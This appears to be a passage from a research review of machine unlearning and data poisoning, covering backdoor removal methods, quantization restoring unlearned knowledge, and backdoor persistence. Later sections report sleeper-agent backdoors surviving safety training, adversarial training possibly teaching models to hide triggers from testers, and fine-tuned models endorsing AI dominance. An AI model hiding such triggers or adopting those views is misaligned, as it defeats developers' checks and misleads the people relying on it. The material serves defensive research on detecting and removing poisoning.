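Training on the noise changes this. In a linear model, for example, each training update adds a multiple of the example's input, including its noise, to the weights. The direction g is a multiple of the weights, so it also contains a trace of the noise.

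In one run on the image classifier, the average of I was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after noisy training on clean data, so about two thirds of the original shift remained. Noise that the model had never seen gave 0.013. With 750 poisoned images, chance alone would usually keep the average within about 0.07 of zero, so −0.234 is strong evidence that the model still depended on the poisoning noise.

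The results can also be expressed as a detection rate. Suppose an auditor sets a threshold on I that wrongly flags 1 percent of fresh noise samples. If unlearning has worked perfectly, the auditor will also flag 1 percent of the poisoned images. The table gives the detection rates, in percent, for the image classifier with 1.5 percent of its data poisoned.

| Method | Accuracy on new images | Poisoned images flagged |
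|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 89.9 | 1.0 (expected) |
| Training on clean data | 90.2 | 2.8 |
| Noisy training on clean data | 87.3 | 1.5 |
| Last layers, continued | 90.2 | 2.7 |
| Last layers, reset | 88.8 | 2.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0 | 2.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1 | 1.8 |

The rate was 2.8 percent before any unlearning, so plain training on clean data did not reduce the trace, though it restored full accuracy. Noisy training did best here, but on GPT-2 it lowered accuracy by roughly ten points.

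Researchers more often check unlearning with a membership inference test, which tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data. The standard version classifies an example as training data if the model's error on it is below a threshold. Most of the eight methods did well on this test, but so did the poisoned model before unlearning. When the auditor allowed only a few false alarms, the test did no better than chance at recognising images that were in the training data. A model that generalises well has low error on many images outside its training data, so low error is weak evidence of membership. Passing the test after unlearning was therefore almost no evidence that the unlearning had worked.

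The noise test needs only one training run, but the tester has to plant the noise beforehand, so it can be used to compare methods and not to diagnose a real attack. A positive result also shows only that some influence remains, not that it is harmful.

### Why the poison stays

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples may move the weights much further than clean examples do, so undoing the move takes more updates than the budget allows. They tested this with logistic regression on ResNet-18 features and found that removing poisoned examples changed the optimal weights far more than removing random clean examples did.

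The second explanation is direction. Poison may move the weights in directions that training on clean data hardly affects. Suppose the purchasing office from the earlier examples predicts a supplier's risk score with a model that has two weights:

risk = w₁ × late deliveries + w₂ × mark

The "mark" is 1 if the supplier's invoices carry an odd symbol and 0 otherwise. In the clean data, no invoice has the symbol, and each late delivery adds 5 points to the risk. An attacker adds a supplier with four late deliveries, the symbol and a risk of 0. If both weights start at zero, training can fit all the data with a weight of w₁ = 5 on late deliveries and w₂ = −20 on the mark.

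The office deletes the attacker's example and continues training on the clean data. Each update changes a weight in proportion to the model's error times that weight's input. The symbol's input is 0 in every clean example, so its weight, w₂, never changes, however long training lasts. A supplier with four late deliveries should score 20 and be dropped, but it still scores 0 if it uses the symbol. Retraining from scratch would start with w₂ at 0 and leave it there.

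In real data, clean examples usually vary a little in most directions, so clean training may correct the weights slowly instead of not at all. Many training procedures also pull every weight slightly towards zero, which would gradually shrink w₂. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the direction hypothesis on linear regression and found that the updates from clean data were nearly at right angles to the change needed to remove the poison. Both checks used simple linear models, which have a single best set of weights, and neither establishes that the same thing happens inside a deep network.

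In the two-weight model, SSD would easily identify w₂, because that weight matters only to the poisoned example. But SSD did not remove the Gaussian poison from ResNet-18 at any setting the researchers tried, even with the full list of poisoned images. Earlier studies had reported that SSD could remove backdoors. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to the more adversarial design of their own attacks.

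### When developers know only some of the poison

One of those earlier studies, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), deals with developers who have identified only a sample of the bad data. It argues that this calls for a different goal from deleting data for privacy. The developer wants the model to give correct answers wherever the manipulation has affected it, even where the examples responsible haven't been identified.

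Researchers planted a backdoor by whitening a few pixels in the bottom right corner of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, 1 percent of the training set, and relabelling them all as aeroplanes. A model trained on these data tends to classify any photograph with the white patch as an aeroplane. Retraining did not remove the backdoor even when developers had identified and excluded 80 percent of the altered photographs. The 100 they missed, among the 49,600 photographs remaining, were enough to teach the new model the backdoor. SISA would have the same problem.

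SSD did much better. With only 10 percent of the poisoned photographs identified, it restored correct answers on images with the patch. But it also lowered accuracy on unaffected images by an average of 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 points on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes.

In the second test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, which changed 10 percent of the training set. Retraining improved steadily as the developers identified more of the swapped labels, but SSD brought no improvement. The researchers explain the contrast by how each corruption is spread over the weights. They calculated the ratio that SSD uses to select weights. A few weights had ratios as high as about 800 for the white patch, much like w₂ in the purchasing model, but none reached 200 for the cats and dogs. Confusion between two classes seems to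 involve many weights that the model also needs for other things, so SSD has no small group to shrink.

The number of possible labels also affects how well unlearning works. In a medical data set where the only labels are "tumour" and "no tumour", a developer who knows that a label is wrong also knows the right one. SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its original answers on the forget set, corrected many errors on these scans even when the developers had identified only a small share of the poison.

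*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) uses "regularity" to mean how much the corrupted examples have in common. If images with a white patch are always labelled "aeroplane", the corruption is highly regular, so a model can learn the rule from a few examples and apply it to every image with the patch. Random labelling mistakes have no common pattern, so if developers miss some, the model may learn the wrong labels for those images, but the damage doesn't spread far. Retraining after removing only some of the corrupted examples is therefore most dangerous when the corruption is a deliberate backdoor, and an attacker who plants one has reason to hide examples.

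Even an unpoisoned data set can contain near-copies of the examples developers remove. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built three image sets and one set of questions and answers in which each target example had many variants. They retrained image classifiers without the target and then tried to reconstruct training images from the weights. They could recover an image that closely resembled the deleted one only when its variants were still in the data.

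The language experiments applied eight unlearning methods to small models of up to 3 billion parameters. Each target question had 50 paraphrases in the training data. After the models unlearned the target, their answers to the paraphrases generally still overlapped with the original answers more than they had before the models learned the material, but less than they had just before unlearning. The remaining paraphrases also made the target itself harder to remove.

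Xu and colleagues treat this as a failure of unlearning, even when the model is retrained. By the never-exposed standard, a model retrained without the target is the correct result, and the remaining influence comes from the paraphrases. A developer dealing with poison has the same practical problem either way, because an attacker can plant many rewordings of one example, and a search for exact copies of the one that investigators found will miss the others. For images, Xu and colleagues propose also deleting the target's closest neighbours, which improved the results. Widening the forget set this way can also remove harmless examples that look similar.

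### Methods that do better

Several newer methods use the identified examples as a sample of the corruption and try to remove the whole pattern. Triantafillou and colleagues call this goal unlearning. Retraining without the identified examples achieves only what they call untraining if some corrupted examples were missed.

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) refines SSD by changing the importance estimate to produce fewer of the extreme values that led SSD to shrink weights the model needed. It also adds an automatic search that dampens more and more weights until the model stops giving the attacker's label to the known poisoned examples. In tests where between one and all of the poisoned examples had been identified, Potion corrected 93.72 percent of the poisoned cases on average, compared with 83.41 percent for SSD and 40.68 percent for retraining. Potion reduced accuracy by an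 average of 1.41 points, compared with 5.68 for SSD.

Potion relies on the same concentration of poison in a few weights, and it breaks down when the labels are wrong at random. REM is an attempt to handle both kinds of corruption. It works in four steps:

1. Add new, untrained neurons to the network.
2. Push the known bad examples out of the original part of the network, using a gentler relative of gradient ascent. This step uses none of the remaining data, so undiscovered poison can't get back in, but general accuracy suffers.
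3. Train the enlarged network on the full training set to restore its accuracy. All the known bad examples pass through the same group of new neurons, while each other example gets its own random selection. The procedure keeps pushing the known bad examples out of the original part, so the network learns the corruption mainly in the new neurons.
4. Delete the new neurons.

In one backdoor test where half the poison had been identified, the original part of the network at first gave the attacker's label to 99 percent of the poisoned images. After five passes through the data, it did so for about 10 percent, roughly the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes.

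The overall score is accuracy on clean test images multiplied by accuracy on corrupted images, judged by their true labels. The researchers averaged it over backdoors, swapped classes and random labels, with 10 to 100 percent of the bad examples identified. On a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, REM scored 73.40, retraining 48.52 and Potion 36.16. After REM, the classifier still mislabeled about 19 percent of the corrupted images, though even a clean classifier would mislabel some. REM also assumes that developers have the full training set and have identified some of the bad examples in it.

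Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, drop both of those assumptions. Their method, CUTS, needs no original training data, but the developers must know what kind of corruption they are dealing with. For a backdoor, they put the trigger on a small set of new images, give them the attacker's label, and train the poisoned model on them briefly. The resulting change in the weights shows roughly which direction strengthens the backdoor. CUTS then moves the weights the opposite way:

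corrected weights = poisoned weights − α × (weights after extra training − poisoned weights)

For backdoors, the method chooses the smallest α at which the attack succeeds on no more than 1 percent of the imitation images.

The researchers tested CUTS on CLIP, a large pre-trained image model, with 2 to 20 percent of the training data poisoned. Their score multiplies accuracy by the share of triggered images on which the attack fails. CUTS averaged 90.3, compared with 94.5 for a model trained only on clean data and 54.5 for Potion, which also used the imitation images in this test. Further training on clean images scored 0 because the backdoor still worked almost every time. This result fits the explanation that clean data cannot correct the direction in which a trigger moves the weights, and it comes from a much larger network than the linear models Pawelczyk and colleagues used.

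CUTS works less well on networks that start from random weights. It also depends on how well the imitation matches the real corruption. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with many real labelling mistakes, the researchers did not know the pattern of errors and imitated it with random labels. CUTS raised accuracy by 2.84 points, while training on the same 1,000 images with their supplied, uncorrupted labels raised it by 5.22. Similarly, developers have to know a backdoor's trigger before they can imitate it.

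*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RELOAD. It needs the retain set and a record of how the error on the full data depended on each weight, which the developer must have saved at the end of training. RELOAD recalculates this on the retain set alone and subtracts the result from the saved record to get the forget set's contribution, so it does not need the forget set itself. It then takes one step of gradient ascent, resets the weights most closely tied to the forget set, and retrains on the retain set. The researchers report that it corrects a model even when only 10 percent of the corrupted data has been identified.

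### Large language models

Most of these results come from image classifiers, which are far smaller than current language models. The GPT-2 model that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested had 355 million parameters. Newatia and colleagues applied RELOAD to a model with 7 billion parameters, but they used it to remove information about particular entities, and no attacker had poisoned the data.

Testing is also harder at this scale. Without a retrained model for comparison, researchers rely on indirect measures. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), these measures do not verify that a model's internal representations have changed. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns that standard benchmarks can give "a false sense of progress". *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that reported success depends on how researchers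 define the target and which data they keep.

We therefore can't use the image results to estimate a success rate for a large language model, but they do give reason to doubt two common reassurances. A backdoor can still work after a model recovers its general accuracy, as it did in CLIP after training on clean images. A developer who retrains a language model on text that still contains a few examples of a trigger phrase also runs the same kind of risk as Goel and colleagues did when they left in 100 photographs.

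## When the unwanted behaviour stops, is its source gone?

Most tests of unlearning measure the repaired model's behaviour, such as how often a trigger still works. A model can pass because the repair removed the source of the bad behaviour, or because the repair added something that counteracts it.

The purchasing office's two-weight model shows the difference. After the attack it had a weight of 5 on late deliveries and −20 on the odd invoice symbol. One repair sets the second weight to 0. Another leaves it at −20 and adds a correction:

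risk = 5 × late deliveries − 20 × mark + 20 × mark

The two repaired models give the same score to every possible supplier, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. But the first repair removed the weight that caused the behaviour, while the second left it in place and suppressed its effect with a correction. If a later change to the model deletes that correction, the second model will again let marked suppliers through.

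Testers of a real model can also try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) recovered most of the hazardous abilities that unlearning had supposedly removed, partly with methods that earlier studies had reported as ineffective.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by the weights instead of the outputs. Their example is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, and the training data had reflected that, a model that had truly lost the fact would have the same weights after unlearning, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols:

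I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers check indirectly. They change the weights in a way that could not teach the model the fact, then see whether the fact comes back. If it does, the information was still in the weights. If it doesn't, the information may be gone, or it may still be there and a different change might have revealed it.

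### Rounding the weights

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and makes a model cheaper to run. With 4 bits a weight can take 16 values, and with 8 bits it can take 256. A simple version rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step, Δ:

Δ = largest absolute weight in the group ÷ 2^(N−1)

When weights are rounded to N bits, the step between rounded values is the largest weight divided by 2^(N−1). If the largest weight is 0.8, the 4-bit step is 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.1. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, the step is 0.00625 and the values round to about 0.519 and 0.538, so the change survives. A move from 0.54 to 0.56 would survive even at 4 bits, because 0.56 rounds to 0.6, but a small change seldom crosses a rounding boundary.

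Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, because developers want to keep its other abilities. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured these changes in a 7-billion-parameter model that had unlearned a set of news articles. The weights had moved by 0.00003 on average, while the gap between adjacent 4-bit values, calculated for the whole model, was 0.268. More than 99.9 percent of the weights therefore rounded to the same value as before unlearning. This made the rounded model almost identical to a rounded copy of the original, which still contained knowledge of the articles.

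Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first drew wide attention to the return of unlearned knowledge after rounding a model's weights, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. With methods that safeguard the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they should have lost, but had 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits. In one case the figure rose from 13 to about 89 percent. Rounding to 8 bits generally restores much less, as *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also found. Unlearning by plain gradient ascent, which has no safeguard, can survive 4-bit rounding, but only after ruining the model.

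The forum post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes a smaller experiment using facts about invented authors, which could not have been in the model's earlier training data. A model trained without those facts gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.10, compared with 0.99 for the model that had learned them. One unlearning method cut this to 0.03, but rounding the weights to 4 bits raised it to 0.67. After another method, which had changed the weights two to four times as much, rounding raised the probability only from 0.09 to 0.21. Deleting a model's smallest weights, another common way to compress it, also brought the answers back.

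### Methods built to survive rounding

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy, later known as SURE, that makes larger changes, but only to the parts of the network most closely tied to the forget set. They found the method very sensitive to its settings.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, trace the problem to where unlearning leaves the weights. A slight shift from that point, in any of several directions, often makes the forgotten text likely again. Their method looks for weights to which the forget set is much more sensitive than the retain set and rounds them during unlearning, so the model has to forget with the rounding already in place. It also confines the changes to the layers that matter most for the forget set.

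The table shows their results for the news articles. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the correct text. "Unlearned" refers to the model after gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour on the retain set.

| Model | Copying the forgotten articles | Facts from the forgotten articles | Facts from the retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 4 bits | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
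| Retrained without the articles, 4 bits | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned, full precision | 14.1 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| Unlearned, 4 bits | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Unlearned with SURE, 4 bits | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Unlearned with the new method, 4 bits | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Rounding reversed both the forgetting and the damage to the retained facts. A developer who checked only the model's usefulness would have seen it improve from 23.1 to 45.8. The retrained model has no hidden copy of the articles to recover, and its scores on them hardly changed when the researchers rounded it. Both remedies bring scores on the forgotten articles close to the retrained model's, but neither preserves as much of the retained material.

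Pushing the score on the forget set too low also makes a model less like one retrained without that data. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a new method kept the copying score for the Harry Potter books at 0.9 after 4-bit rounding. A model retrained without the books scored 14.0, since any model continuing a passage will get some of the words right.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, tackle the size of the changes directly. With existing methods, they found, the typical change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the 4-bit step. Their method, MANSU, works in three steps:

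1. Find the layers that contribute most to the answers the model should forget.
2. Unlearn by changing only those layers, leaving alone the weights that matter most to the retain set.
3. Enlarge any change that is too small to survive rounding until it does.

On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, MANSU cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 76 to 43 percent, and rounding lowered it to 39 percent. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by only three points. The forgetting survived rounding but was partial, since guessing among four answers would give 25 percent. On a Qwen model of the same size, accuracy fell only from 80 to 62 percent, and then to 58 percent after rounding.

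Sadhu and colleagues also propose a test of the model's internals. It estimates how much each connection in the relevant part of the network contributes to the answers, before and after unlearning, and divides the total change by the original total. A score near 0 means the connections contribute about as much as before. One older method, which redirects the model's internal signals, reduced accuracy on the biology test from 76 to 62 percent but scored only 0.04, which suggests that it suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. Sadhu and colleagues accept that a high score alone does not prove removal. MANSU scored 1.14, although its model retained some of the knowledge, and another method scored 1.43 after ruining the model's general knowledge.

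Other attempts have done less well. Mishra and Mehreen's remedy pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original outputs by a minimum margin. They report that it helps, but their figures don't support this. After 4-bit rounding, the versions they tried had copying scores of 24.2 to 37.0, compared with 24.4 without the remedy. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods on three benchmarks and found that none combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to 4-bit rounding.

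### Harmless training can bring it back

Developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. An unlearned model sometimes recovers the forgotten material after fine-tuning on data that contain nothing about it. A model that was never exposed to the material could not learn it from those data.

Researchers had thought that unlearned knowledge returned mainly when the new training data were on the same topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that this evidence was flawed, because an earlier benchmark used larger sets of related text and so trained models on them for more steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps, most of the difference between related and unrelated text disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text brought back about as much knowledge as text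 about the books.

The researchers then tested whether shared topic or shared wording did more to restore forgotten answers, using questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made models unlearn ten of these authors, including one called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They then trained some models on other questions about the same ten, such as where they were born, and others on questions about different authors that used the same wording as the forgotten questions, "What is the full name of the author born in...". Training on the same wording restored the forgotten names more effectively with all three unlearning methods. At one stage of unlearning by gradient ascent, it brought names back quickly, while training on the same authors brought back none.

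Unlearning may have partly taught the model not to answer questions of that form, and training on similar questions may have reversed this. A remedy tested by Yoon, Hong and colleagues fits this explanation. When they reworded the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, harmless training brought back less of the forgotten material, and unlearning did less damage to the model's other abilities.

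In a large model, researchers can only infer what has happened to the weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks small enough to interpret directly. Each network learned a logical rule made of several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on". The first layer's weights show which clauses the network has learned.

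The researchers erased one clause in three ways, each time until the network no longer detected it, then trained the network only on the other clauses. The table shows how often the erased clause came back, meaning the network again detected at least 80 percent of that clause's examples. The last column compares the direction of the clause's weights before and after erasure, where 0 means unchanged and 1 means unrelated.

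| Erasure method | Clause came back | Change in the clause's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 0.000 to 0.002 |
| Subtracting a learned change | 83% | 0.004 to 0.017 |
| Training a new network | 0% | about 1 |

The first two methods barely changed the network's weights but stopped it from detecting the clause. Later training moved the weights mostly along the line between their erased and original values, which suggests it was reversing the erasure rather than just disturbing the weights at random. The subtraction method is closely related to CUTS, whose good scores against backdoors came from tests of outputs.

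In the third method, a new network learned to imitate the old one using only examples of the other clauses. Its weights show directly that the old encoding was gone. The recovery test alone would have been weaker evidence. This network also failed to relearn the clause from the full original data, which included it, so a failure to recover something can mean that the network has become hard to train. Developers cannot count on imitation being this clean in larger models, where a new model may pick up other traits of the old one.

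### Where removal seems to work

Deeb and Roger designed a test that gives hidden information a good chance to reappear. A model unlearns a set of facts, trains again on some of them, and then answers questions about the rest. The facts are independent, so learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help the model infer that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. Any large gain on the remaining facts must come from information the model already had.

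The experiments mainly used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three unlearning methods. One combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on other data, one trained the model on wrong answers, and one, called RMU, disrupted the model's internal signals on the target topics. Three of the four data sets contained facts from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text. On these, after extra training, the unlearned models regained at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same training. Most of the accuracy came back even when the unlearning was strong enough to damage the model's general abilities.

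The result was different for the fourth set, which contained random birth years for people with random names. The model had learned these by fine-tuning. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was under 35 percent. Guessing among four answers gives a rate of at least 25 percent, so the model had recovered little or nothing. After RMU, the recovery rate remained high.

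An earlier version of the experiment had suggested the opposite, that the birthdays were recoverable. Some names in that version appeared more than once with different birthdays. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find these duplicates, and the result changed when they replaced them.

Another of their experiments is evidence that the test can detect hidden birthdays. They trained birthdays into the first half of a network's layers and then ran unlearning on the second half only, so the information had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell to 35 percent, and the extra training brought it back to 83 percent. The test can still miss information if each fact is hidden in a different way. It also requires independent facts, so it can't show whether a general ability is gone.

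Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. The randomness of the birthdays might also matter, because a model has to memorise each one separately. But the exact years of unrelated historical events are nearly as isolated from one another, and the model's knowledge of those came back.

Unlearning does not always remove fine-tuned facts, though. Yoon, Hong and colleagues' experiments and the forum post also used fine-tuned facts about invented authors, and information about them returned after harmless training or rounding. The experiments used different unlearning methods and settings, and Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. Their result still shows that unlearning can remove information from a language model. It also shows that success on recently added facts, which many benchmarks use for convenience, is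 weak evidence that unlearning can remove what a model learned in pretraining.

Developers who find poison in their fine-tuning data can often repair the model more reliably by repeating the fine-tuning than by unlearning. If they saved the model before fine-tuning, they can fine-tune that saved version again without the poison. Like any retraining, this works only if they have found all of the poison. It also requires that none of the poison was in the pretraining data.

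### Do backdoors survive later training?

A backdoored model may go through much more training before anyone uses it, including safety training meant to make it helpful and harmless. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that such training may not remove the backdoor. They gave models backdoors that made them write insecure code. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the backdoors still worked after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

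In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), this may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. Such a model would stop reacting to the testers' imitations of the trigger but still react to the real one. The developers' tests would then show an improvement even though the attacker's backdoor still worked.

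Later research found that backdoors don't always survive further training. Several groups, including Souly and colleagues (2025) in a study of poisoning, explored fine-tuning on clean data as an inexpensive way to weaken them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* examined how later fine-tuning affected ordinary backdoors, which nobody had specially designed to last, in agents that use tools. Depending on the case, fine-tuning erased the backdoor, weakened it, left it in place or rerouted it.

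The design of the backdoor also matters. Cui and colleagues (2026) built one so that the updates from clean training would push the weights in the same direction as the poison. That is a harder case than the purchasing model's w₂, which clean training left alone.

As with CLIP, normal accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show that a backdoor is gone. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time after the model was fine-tuned for an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55 percent, compared with 91.68 percent for a model that never had the backdoor.

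## Can the influence persist in inferences and later models?

Suppose a model has learned that Anna is Ben's mother, that Ben is Carl's father, and that Anna is Carl's grandmother. Unlearning the third fact achieves little while the model retains the first two, because anyone can extract those and infer the third. Influence can outlast a repair whenever it has spread beyond the examples that introduced it. It may have become a conclusion or a general tendency, or passed into another model's weights.

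### Facts that follow from other facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody could deduce it from what the model still knows. In symbols:

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

Here k is the target fact, K the facts the model knew, U the facts that unlearning removed, and R a set of rules, such as "a parent's mother is a grandmother". Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules.

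To deeply unlearn that Anna is Carl's grandmother, a method must remove that fact and at least one of the two parent facts. There are therefore two minimal sets to remove, each containing two facts. Wu and colleagues measure success by recall, the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever set gives the best score. Removing only the grandmother fact scores 50 percent. Removing every fact would score 100 percent, so they also measure accuracy, the share of all other facts that survive.

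They fine-tuned four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They then tried four unlearning methods on 55 of the family facts, one fact at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage to other facts. But no method averaged at least 80 percent on both recall and accuracy in any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 did best, keeping 77 percent of the other facts once recall reached 80 percent. Deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten facts, and the accidental damage fell mostly on other family relationships.

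Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested larger models on facts about Harry Potter characters that the models had already learned. For each of 100 target facts, they searched for supporting paths, which are chains of other facts that imply the target. For example, a model that has learned that Arthur is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings. Forgetting either fact breaks that path. They then compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact found, and the targets plus a selection of supporting facts that breaks every path. For the third set, they chose the selection with the lowest total model confidence, which favors facts the model is less confident about.

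The table gives their results for gradient ascent, in percent. A path scores 0 if the model is as confident in the path's weakest fact as it was before unlearning, and 100 if the model now gets one of the path's facts wrong. Before unlearning, Qwen scored 90.0 on the reasoning test and Gemma scored 81.4.

| Model and forget set | Supporting paths weakened | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
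|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 79.9 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all supporting facts | 96.3 | 70.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, cheapest cut | 92.6 | 74.5 | 88.6 |
| Gemma4-31B, targets only | 55.2 | 88.8 | 74.0 |
| Gemma4-31B, all supporting facts | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma4-31B, cheapest cut | 69.0 | 90.5 | 69.8 |

The unlearning that gave Gemma a perfect score for weakened paths also changed its answer to every question about nearby facts and reduced its reasoning test score to zero. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 76.0 to 73.8 percent. In Qwen, unlearning the targets alone weakened most of the supporting paths when the researchers trained all the weights. When they trained only an adapter, however, gradient ascent scored 10.9, and three of the other four methods scored below zero, meaning that Qwen had become more confident in the supporting facts.

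Both studies measure whether the premises for a deduction remain in the model, not how often the model makes the deduction itself. A deducible fact is also not always a sign of leftover influence. If the model learned from clean sources who Anna's and Ben's children are, a model retrained without the grandmother statement could make the same deduction, so the never-exposed standard allows it. If those facts also came from the compromised source, they belong in the forget set. Deep unlearning matters most to someone who wants a fact removed regardless of its source, such as a person protecting a secret.

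### Facts that no example states

A model can also learn a fact that appears in none of its training examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". Each place had about 5,000 examples, all using known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. City 50337 was Paris, which no example mentioned. When asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in or what people ate there, the models answered correctly more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses, without writing out any reasoning. In another task, models trained on the results of single coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased.

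The researchers also put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt of a model that had not trained on them, and this worked less well than fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that the fine-tuned models had drawn the conclusion during training, rather than recalling examples when asked a question. If so, the conclusion is in the weights, and unlearning a handful of the distances probably wouldn't remove it.

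The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs, and GPT-4 did better on the tasks given to both models. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could then identify which had produced sample replies, but only for some behaviours. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed altogether. Since the stronger model did better in both studies, these results may understate what current models can do.

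This limits what developers can achieve by filtering training data for specific content. A filter that deletes every statement that City 50337 is Paris would delete nothing from Treutlein and colleagues' training set. Filtering by topic works better because it also removes many of the hints. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for knowledge about biological threats, in which a list of terms picks out suspicious documents and a small classifier then reviews them. The filter uses less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), filtering holds up better than unlearning when someone later tries to fine-tune the knowledge back in.

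Filtering also removes harmless data. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a filter that caught 98 percent of the unwanted material, but only 44 percent of what it removed was unwanted, and it removed over 8 percent of the training data. Filtering by topic also requires knowing which topic to remove, and the next two kinds of influence can come from data on unrelated topics.

### Narrow training, broad changes

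In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned well-behaved models to write insecure code. The models then endorsed AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny in conversations unrelated to code. Later studies found similar effects after training on bad medical or financial advice.

The rate of misaligned answers varies with the model, the data and the test questions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate from 0 to 40.7 percent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reported a rate of 27.7 percent.

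Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied how the misbehaviour spreads. They built 12 sets of bad answers by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and trained a separate model on each set. Another model scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded gibberish from models that training had broken. The misbehaviour carried over more strongly to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject. A model trained to be a bad medical tutor was therefore more likely to be a bad sports tutor than a bad critic of medical writing.

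One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a character the model could already play. In the persona study, researchers found a pattern in the model's internal signals that seems to correspond to such a character. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. A model with no bad training became misaligned when the researchers added the pattern to it.

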